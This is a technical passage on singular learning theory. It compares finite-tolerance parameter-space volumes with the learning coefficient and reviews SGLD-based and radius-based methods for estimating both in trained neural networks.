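The volumes 100ε and ε^(3/4) cross over at ε\* = 10⁻⁸. The crossover depends heavily on the difference between the exponents. With the same constants, it is 10⁻⁴ if the exponents differ by ½ and 10⁻²⁰⁰ if they differ by 0.01. The formula also assumes that both power laws hold at ε\*, and the near-flat example shows that they may not.

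Exponents in large networks can differ by hundreds or thousands. The ratio of the volumes is

V_B/V_A = (ε\*/ε)^(λ_A − λ_B),

so a large difference makes the crossover abrupt. At a tolerance 10% below ε\*, basin B is less than 3% larger if the exponents differ by ¼, but about 38,000 times larger if they differ by 100.

An abrupt crossover may still happen at a very small tolerance, because the constants in large networks can also differ enormously. In a quadratic basin with 10,000 parameters, dividing every curvature by ten multiplies the volume by 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. If basin A's constant is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ times basin B's, the crossover is at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ when the exponents differ by 1,000 and at 10⁻⁵⁰ when they differ by 100. The crossover tolerance depends on the logarithm of C_A/C_B divided by the difference in exponents, and both the logarithm and the difference can grow with network size.

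### The tolerance that n observations set

The amount of data gives one way to choose ε. In the integral for the total Bayesian weight, n∫e^(−nt)V(t) dt, the volume V(t) increases with t and the factor e^(−nt) decreases. Their product peaks where the derivative of log V(t) − nt is zero, which means V′(t)/V(t) = n, or

t = λ(t)/n.

For a model with a small exponent, n observations correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n. For a model whose slope is 500, a million observations correspond to a tolerance of 5 × 10⁻⁴ rather than 10⁻⁶. In the near-flat model, the average of nK(w) under the density proportional to e^(−nK) is 0.503 at n = 10⁴, where the second weight hardly counts as a parameter. The average rises to 0.754 at n = 10⁶ and 1.000 at n = 10⁸.

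The best tolerance for the two-part message of Urdshals and colleagues also has the form λ/n. The parameter that best fits n observations is typically about 1/n away from the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so specifying a distribution much more finely than that lengthens the first part of the message without shortening the second. For a volume Cε^λ, a tolerance ten times the best one adds about 6.7λ nats to the total message length, and a tolerance one tenth of the best adds about 1.4λ nats.

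Sample size also determines whether a minimum with slightly higher loss can give the shorter message. Urdshals and colleagues compare minima by nL + λ log n, where L is the loss at the minimum and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 nats higher than another but a coefficient smaller by 10. The minimum with the smaller coefficient gives the shorter message until n reaches about 9,100, when 0.01n overtakes 10 log n. The constants in the volume law shift this point, because they add a fixed number of nats to the comparison.

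Methods that estimate λ by sampling also have a tolerance, which their temperature sets. Urdshals and colleagues draw parameters near the trained weights with density proportional to e^(−nβL_n), multiplied by a factor that keeps them close, so nβ acts as the number of observations. For the Pythia language models they set nβ to 30 because the theoretically recommended β, 1/log n, did not give stable estimates. Their estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks were on average 3.3 nats worse than the trained one, which is a very coarse tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet that temperature controls the resolution at which sampling measures the loss, but say that this effect is not fully understood.

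The match between ε and λ(ε)/n comes from Bayesian prediction and coding, which differ from ordinary training. Levine considers it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing ε to suit the purpose. For instance, someone who trains the same network from several random seeds could set ε to about the variance between the results.

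### Learning capacity

We can also replace λ with a quantity defined at finite n. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, define the learning capacity

C(n) = n² d² log Z/dn²,

where Z(n) is the evidence, and average it over data sets. If Z is proportional to n^(−λ), then C(n) = λ. In their analogy with physics, n is the inverse of temperature and C is the heat capacity, which shows how many ways of storing energy are active at a given temperature.

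Their simplest example estimates the mean of a D-dimensional Gaussian distribution under a Gaussian prior. The capacity is

C(n) = (D/2)/(1 + n₀/n)²,

where n₀ is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. At n = n₀ the capacity is only a quarter of its limit D/2, and at n = 10n₀ it is 83%. If different directions have very different values of n₀, the capacity rises in steps, with a plateau after each group of directions begins to count.

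LaMont and Wiggins also computed the capacity for a mixture of two exponential distributions, which has three free parameters. With 100 observations, the capacity was 1.5 (the regular value d/2) when the true distribution was an equal mixture with decay rates of 1 and 10. When the true distribution was a single exponential, the capacity was 0.61, not far above the ½ of a one-parameter model. Other examples in their paper have capacities above d/2 at finite n, although λ cannot exceed d/2 at an interior minimum.

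If the mean of the Gaussian must be an integer in each dimension, the capacity stays near D/2 while the uncertainty is much wider than the gaps between integers. The capacity falls to zero once there is enough data to identify the right integers. Computers store network weights with finite precision, so a real network also has a tolerance below which the continuous volume law no longer describes its available parameters.

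Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated the capacity of trained networks from how held-out loss falls as the training set grows. They trained about 100 networks at each sample size and differentiated a curve fitted to the average losses. With 50,000 images, a fully connected network with 78,902 weights had a capacity of 609 ± 560 on handwritten digits, or 0.8% of its number of weights. A residual network with 298,542 weights had a capacity of 5,805 ± 1,145 on photographs of objects, or 1.9%. A regular model would have 50% in the limit.

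For most of the networks, the capacity levelled off at both small and large n. The fitted curve was a sigmoid, which levels off at both ends by construction, although Chen and colleagues report that a polynomial gave similar estimates. They equate the value at large n with λ, but a plateau over the measured range could end with more data, as the plateau at ½ does in the near-flat model. If the held-out loss approaches its limit as n^(−α) with α below 1, the capacity doesn't level off but grows as n^(1−α). The estimates come from networks trained by stochastic gradient descent rather than from Bayesian averages. Chen and colleagues got much larger values when they sampled approximately from the Bayesian distribution.

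### Exponent or volume

Lau and colleagues prefer the exponent because the number of bits needed to single out a near-minimal set depends on ε and so has "no intrinsic meaning". Furman and Lau add that removing the arbitrary ε requires knowing how V depends on it, and λ describes that dependence for ε near zero. In the description length, λ multiplies log n, while the constant C adds an amount that does not change with n. The exponent is also unchanged by any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse.

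Unlike the learning coefficient, the slope λ(ε) can depend on the choice of coordinate. For K = w², the slope in w is ½ at every tolerance. If we change the parameter to u, where w = u + u³, the slope is 0.36 at ε = 0.39 and 0.49 at ε = 0.01, and it approaches ½ as ε goes to 0.

Scherlis and Belrose want to know V(ε) itself, over the full range of ε, because they aim to compare unrelated regions of parameter space, such as those around networks that generalize well and badly. Two regions with the same exponent can have very different volumes. The volume hypothesis is also about how much space a set of networks fills, not how fast that space shrinks as ε decreases. A region's description length depends on its whole log-volume, including the constant term.

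Scherlis and Belrose partly answer the objection about coordinates by using the initialization distribution. A change of coordinates alters the volume of a region, but the probability that random initialization lands there stays the same as long as the distribution is transformed too. The result depends instead on the chosen distribution. Because their tolerance applies to changes in predictions, they can also study networks that are not at a minimum of the loss, for which the local learning coefficient is undefined.

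Other researchers also measure volume without taking a limit. Pakman and colleagues use the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that weights each level of accuracy in inverse proportion to its estimated volume. The algorithm updates these estimates until it visits all levels about equally often, which gives the volume at every level rather than a single slope. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) fixes the distance from a trained network instead of the tolerance, and divides the log-volume of good solutions at that distance by the number of parameters.

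The case for volume is stronger when we compare two trained networks at a stated tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that, at a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the volume for Pythia 31M is one in 10 to the power 360 million. Even with the largest possible exponent, d/2, the factor ε^λ accounts for only about 31 million of those 360 million powers of ten, and the constant accounts for the rest. Much of that constant may be the same for two networks with the same architecture and would cancel in a comparison, but the remainder could still outweigh the difference in their exponents.

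## Estimating the exponent and the volume in trained networks

Nobody can compute λ or V(ε) exactly for most trained networks, so researchers estimate them. One family of methods estimates the exponent by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and recording how much the loss rises. Another estimates the volume by measuring how far the weights can move along random straight lines before the loss exceeds a tolerance. The two kinds of method can disagree even on losses simple enough to solve by hand.

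### The average loss of a random draw

Suppose that V(ε) = Cε^λ, and draw w with density proportional to e^(−nβK(w)). The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the density favours low loss. Write t = nβ. The excess loss s of a draw then has density proportional to V′(s)e^(−ts), which is proportional to s^(λ−1)e^(−ts), so

mean of tK = t∫s^λ e^(−ts) ds / ∫s^(λ−1) e^(−ts) ds = Γ(λ + 1)/Γ(λ) = λ.

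The constant C cancels, so we can find the exponent without knowing the volume. For a quadratic loss the exponent is d/2, and each direction contributes ½ regardless of its curvature. The loss rises faster along a steeper direction, but the draws also stay closer to the minimum, and the two effects cancel.

The variance of tK is also λ, so when λ = 1,000, a single draw of tK is typically within about 3% of λ.

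If the volume does not follow an exact power law, integration by parts shows that the mean of tK is an average of the finite-tolerance exponent λ(s), weighted by V(s)e^(−ts). This average describes the exponent at tolerances around λ/t rather than its limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

### The sampling estimator

Lau and colleagues turn this identity into an estimate of the local learning coefficient at a trained network w\*,

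λ̂ = nβ [mean of L_n(w) − L_n(w\*)], with β = 1/log n,

where L_n is the training loss. The choice of β comes from the free-energy formula. At inverse temperature β, the mean of nL_n is about nL_n(w\*) + λ/β, which matches the formula's leading terms, nL_n(w\*) + λ log n, when β = 1/log n. With a million observations, nβ is about 72,000. A model with λ = 1,000 is then sampled at a tolerance of about 0.014 nats, compared with 0.001 at β = 1.

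To keep the draws near w\*, Lau and colleagues multiply the density by exp(−½γ|w − w\*|²), a Gaussian pull of strength γ. They draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. Starting from w\*, each step replaces w by

w − (η/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √η ξ,

where η is the step size, L_m is the loss on a small batch of data and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

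On a quadratic loss we can calculate the effect of the step size η. A direction of curvature μ has total stiffness a = nβμ + γ. Finite steps inflate its contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − ηa/4), and the chain diverges once ηa reaches 4. The chain also takes about 1/(ηa) steps to spread out fully along that direction. The largest stiffness therefore limits the step size, and the smallest determines how many steps the run must have, which is at least a quarter of the ratio of the largest stiffness to the smallest.

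This agrees with the practical advice of Lau and colleagues, who found that small steps or short runs give underestimates, while large steps give overestimates or numerical overflow. They recommend discarding samples until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. To choose the step size, they calculate how often a sampler that corrects its numerical errors would accept the same steps, and aim for 90 to 95%. (Their appendix recommends larger steps when acceptance is too low, but low acceptance calls for smaller ones.)

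If a sampling run stops long before the samples have spread out along each direction, the estimate measures sharpness, not degeneracy. After T steps of such a run, each weight has a variance of about ηT, so the average rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

### The unproved step about the Gaussian pull

Watanabe proved in 2013 that an estimate of this kind is unbiased in the limit of large n when the parameters lie in a closed, bounded region. A Gaussian pull has no sharp boundary, so this result does not directly cover it. Lau and colleagues show that the average loss gives the exponent of the Gaussian-weighted integral, but they only conjecture that this exponent equals the local learning coefficient, under conditions on γ that nobody has worked out.

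Without some condition, the Gaussian-weighted average may not recover the local coefficient. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the local coefficient at w\* = (0, 1) is ½, but with γ = 1 and nβ = 10⁵ the exact average is 0.246. This is close to ¼, the coefficient on the other axis of minima, which is one unit away. A fixed Gaussian gives that axis positive weight, and its larger low-loss volume dominates as n grows. With γ = 100, the average is 0.500.

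But if the pull γ toward the trained weights is strong, the estimate can miss real curvature. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½μ/(μ + δ) to the estimate instead of ½, where δ = γ/(nβ). The estimate is then half of MacKay's effective dimension at that δ, and directions with curvature well below δ add almost nothing to it.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* measured this dependence by varying only the sampler's settings on one trained model. The estimate was log-linear in γ at each of several step sizes. The exponent itself does not depend on γ, so this relationship comes from the measurement. A quadratic loss with curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale could produce it, because each tenfold increase in γ would then suppress the same number of additional directions.

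### Deep linear networks as a test

Deep linear networks have known learning coefficients, so Lau and colleagues could compare their estimates with theory. They generated networks of about 1,000 to 100 million parameters with random depths, widths and ranks, and generated as many as a million training examples for each. Every run used γ = 1 and kept only the last 10% of the samples. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across all sizes, including when w\* was a minimum found by training rather than the true parameter.

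Lau and colleagues stress that each model size needs its own tuning. They used 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks and 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, and some runs diverged.

These settings also suggest that the pull did little to keep the samples local. In the largest networks, the noise could move a weight by only about √(50,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸), or 0.03, along a flat direction. A pull of strength 1 would need about 50 million steps to take full effect. The length of the run therefore set the size of the neighbourhood, which may be why a fixed γ caused no visible problems.

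Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that Lau and colleagues compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient on the minimum set, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient at the point they sampled. Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark in which they know the local coefficient exactly, both at the most degenerate minima and at more typical ones. They tested plain SGLD and four other samplers on networks of up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate minima and about 10,000 for typical ones.

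Two samplers that adapt each weight's step size to its recent gradients did best on the large networks. They stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks in the right order. Adaptive steps help with unequal stiffness because steep directions no longer force small steps everywhere. Plain SGLD could also reach an average error near zero at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged there.

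In the smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated λ at typical minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. These errors could bias a comparison between two trained networks if one is more degenerate than the other.

There is also no proof that these samplers converge on such losses. The standard proofs require a limit on how fast the gradient grows, typically in proportion to the distance moved. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the proofs they survey cover only N = 1, where the minimum is not degenerate. They regard the samplers' good results as still unexplained by theory. They also caution that deep linear networks always have λ = q/2, so success on these networks does not show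 that a sampler can handle the stronger degeneracy of other models.

### Exact values that the estimator missed

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (August 2026) studies two-parameter polynomial networks with this stronger degeneracy. It compares their exact coefficients with SGLD estimates, using γ = 1, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and five chains of 10,000 steps for every estimate. The table gives the results for activation degree a = 2.

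| Depth L | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD also underestimated the coefficient for a = 3 and a = 4 wherever an exact value was available, and it overflowed for the largest networks. The estimates for a = 2 rank the depths correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. From depth 1 to depth 5, the exact coefficient falls by a factor of 31 and the estimate by a factor of more than 100.

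Much of the shortfall probably arises because the runs are too short. At depth 5 the loss grows as roughly the 124th power of one weight, so even at ε = 10⁻⁴ the low-loss region extends to a distance of nearly 1. In 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵, the noise moves a weight by only about √0.1, or 0.32, so most samples would never reach the part of the region where the loss starts to rise. At depth 1 the loss grows as a fourth power, and the low-loss region extends only to about 0.1, which the chain can cross.

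The paper notes that the estimator is sensitive to its settings and that only one choice was tried. The result therefore shows how badly an untuned estimate can fail, but it doesn't establish what SGLD could do with longer runs. Sampling also did not save time on the shallow networks. At depth 1 it took 461 seconds, while the exact calculation took less than a tenth of a second.

### Calibrating without the answer

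Ordinary networks have no exact value to tune against. For these cases, *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) calibrates by running four chains at each of 25 combinations of step size and γ. It accepts a combination only if the chains agree and contain enough effectively independent samples. It then selects the accepted combination with the least relative variation and checks the result with a run about nine times longer.

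The longer run is important to this check because agreement between chains alone does not rule out the kind of error in the table. Chains that all start at w\* can agree simply because none has travelled far.

An adaptive sampler can make bad settings easier to spot. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that when the steps are too large, one of their adaptive samplers, based on the RMSProp training method, gives estimates far above d/2 or overflows. Plain SGLD can instead return a wrong number that looks plausible. In a small transformer, the same adaptive sampler gave consistent curves for an attention head's coefficient over training where plain SGLD did not, though consistent curves can still be inaccurate. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also uses adaptive steps of this type, with a Gaussian pull, to study agents using regret in place of the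 loss.

Lau and colleagues rely on the relative values of their λ estimates when they cannot calibrate them. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and varied one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even among networks that had reached nearly zero training loss. They kept the sampler's settings fixed within each set of experiments and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

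This is good evidence that the estimate responds to something that matters for generalization, but weaker evidence that degeneracy is responsible. Most of these chains ran for about 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, enough to move a weight by about 0.02 along a flat direction. If the chains had not yet spread out fully along many of the directions, the estimates would partly reflect the sum of the curvatures, and a change in sharpness could produce the same pattern.

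### Measuring the distance to the edge

Volume estimates usually start from radii. Huang, Emam and colleagues used the method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019). From a trained network w\*, choose a random direction u and find the distance r(u) at which the loss first exceeds a cutoff. The points reachable from w\* along straight lines without crossing the cutoff form a star-shaped region. In polar coordinates, its volume is

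V_star = v_d × mean of r(u)^d,

where v_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions and the mean is over all directions. Huang and colleagues averaged over 3,000 random directions for networks trained on a toy spiral problem and on photographs of house numbers. They found a strong correlation between the logarithm of the volume and generalization at several cutoffs.

The average of r^d is hard to estimate because d is so large. In a network with a million weights, a 1% longer radius multiplies r^d by about 10^4,300, so the longest radius in the sample determines almost the whole average. The formula is correct in expectation, but almost every individual estimate is far too small.

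Scherlis and Belrose analyse this for an ellipsoid. In many dimensions, the square of a typical radius is close to the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes, while the true volume depends on their geometric mean. If an ellipsoid has 1,000 dimensions, with half its semi-axes equal to 1 and half equal to 10, the product of the semi-axes is 10⁵⁰⁰. A typical radius is about 1.41, and raising it to the 1,000th power gives only about 10¹⁴⁸.

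For a quadratic loss, a typical radius depends on the sum of the curvatures, while the true volume depends on their product. When no small group of directions dominates, the simple estimate ranks networks by the sum of their Hessian eigenvalues, and so does a short SGLD run.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant one, measure the radius r along Pu, and divide r^d by |Pu|^d to correct for the uneven sampling. If the region is an ellipsoid centred on w\* and P is proportional to H^(−1/2), every direction gives the exact volume. In large networks they build P from the running averages of squared gradients kept by Adam, a common training algorithm.

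Researchers can compare different choices of P without knowing the true volume, because a larger estimate is almost certainly a better one. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^(−m). In a network of 4,810 parameters trained on handwritten digits, the researchers were surprised to find that approximations to the diagonal of the Hessian raised the estimate far more than the full Hessian did.

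They also applied the method to a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier and to Pythia 31M, usually with a cutoff of 0.01 nats. Pythia's volume fell steadily through most of training, to 10^(−3.6×10⁸). They trained a second, "poisoned" image classifier with an added loss term that encouraged errors on a separate set of images. Its volume was at first larger than the normal network's but became smaller after about 30,000 steps, by which point it performed much worse than the normal network on new images.

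The Pythia figure corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 or 32 bits commonly used to store one, so the true volume may be much larger than the estimate. Part of the 39 bits could instead reflect trained weights far outside the initialization distribution, where the Gaussian density is small.

Fan and colleagues use the simpler estimator with 500 directions and interpret only the relative sizes of minima, because the absolute estimates almost always grow as they add directions. Their trends looked the same with 50 directions, which shows that the ranking is stable, but a ranking by average curvature would also be stable.

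### Why the slope is d/2 whatever λ is

Scherlis and Belrose found a slope of about d/2 for Pythia, which they suggest may come from the Gaussian weighting or from their choice of cost. Their cost is the divergence from the trained network's predictions, which they expect to be less singular than the training loss. They propose testing the first explanation by replacing the weighting with a quadratic term in the cost.

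The divergence is still singular. The symmetries of attention heads leave every prediction unchanged, so the divergence has flat directions too. A calculation suggests that the slope has a simpler source, the radius measurement itself.

Along a fixed direction u, the excess loss close to the minimum is ½r²uᵀHu. Unless the Hessian is zero, a random direction almost certainly has some component along a positive eigenvector, so uᵀHu is positive. The radius is then

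r(u) ≈ √(2ε/uᵀHu),

and r(u)^d is proportional to ε^(d/2). An average over any fixed sample of such directions has the same slope once ε is small. A single positive eigenvalue is enough to give this result, even if every other direction is exactly flat. Choosing directions with a fixed matrix P does not help, because the radius along each of them still grows as √ε.

Suppose the loss K is the sum of the squares of r parameters, in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The true exponent is r/2. A ray with unit direction u reaches the edge of the ball before the loss reaches ε only if the squared components of u along the r curved directions sum to less than ε, which has probability of order ε^(r/2). These nearly flat rays contribute most of the volume, but a random sample almost never includes them.

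With d = 20, r = 10 and ε = 0.01, about one direction in 80 million is flat enough to reach the edge of the ball. The table compares the true volume with a typical estimate from 1,000 random directions.

| Tolerance ε | True share of the ball | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻²³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 10⁻³³ |

The true volume has slope λ = 5, while the estimates have slope d/2 = 10. A long enough SGLD run on the same loss would give 5, because the noise gradually spreads the weights along the flat directions while the gradient confines them along the curved ones.

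The slope that Scherlis and Belrose measured shows that the cost function is close to quadratic along the rays they sampled. This would also be true at a highly degenerate minimum, so the slope is not evidence against a smaller λ.

Blowing up w\* gives a coordinate with ratio d/k, where k is the lowest total degree of any term in the loss. This ratio is also the slope along typical rays. Since λ is the smallest ratio over all charts, the slope is always at least λ. For w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, the slope is 2/6 = ⅓ and λ is ¼.

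Even infinitely many rays may not give the right exponent, because straight lines cannot follow a curved valley. For the two-weight loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² at (1, 1), the complete star-shaped region has a length proportional to ε^(1/4) and a width proportional to ε^(1/2). Its area therefore shrinks with exponent ¾, compared with ½ for the true low-loss area and 1 for any fixed sample of rays.

### Turning average losses into a volume

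Scherlis and Belrose suggest checking their volumes with SGLD through thermodynamic integration, which combines average losses from many temperatures. Let Z(t) be the integral of e^(−tK) over the region W. The derivative of log Z(t) is minus the mean of K, so

log(Vol(W)/Z(t)) = ∫ (mean of sK) ds/s, taken from s = 0 to t,

where the mean at each s uses the density proportional to e^(−sK). For a power law, Z(t) equals V(1/t) times Γ(λ + 1), so the integral recovers the volume, including the constant that a single estimate of λ leaves out. Under the initialization distribution, Vol(W) is replaced by 1.

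This method can follow curved valleys and does not depend on happening to sample the right few directions. But the sampler has to spread out fully at every temperature, and small errors in the averages accumulate. If λ is a million, a consistent 1% error in the averages as t rises from 100 to 100,000 changes the estimated volume by a factor of 10^30,000.
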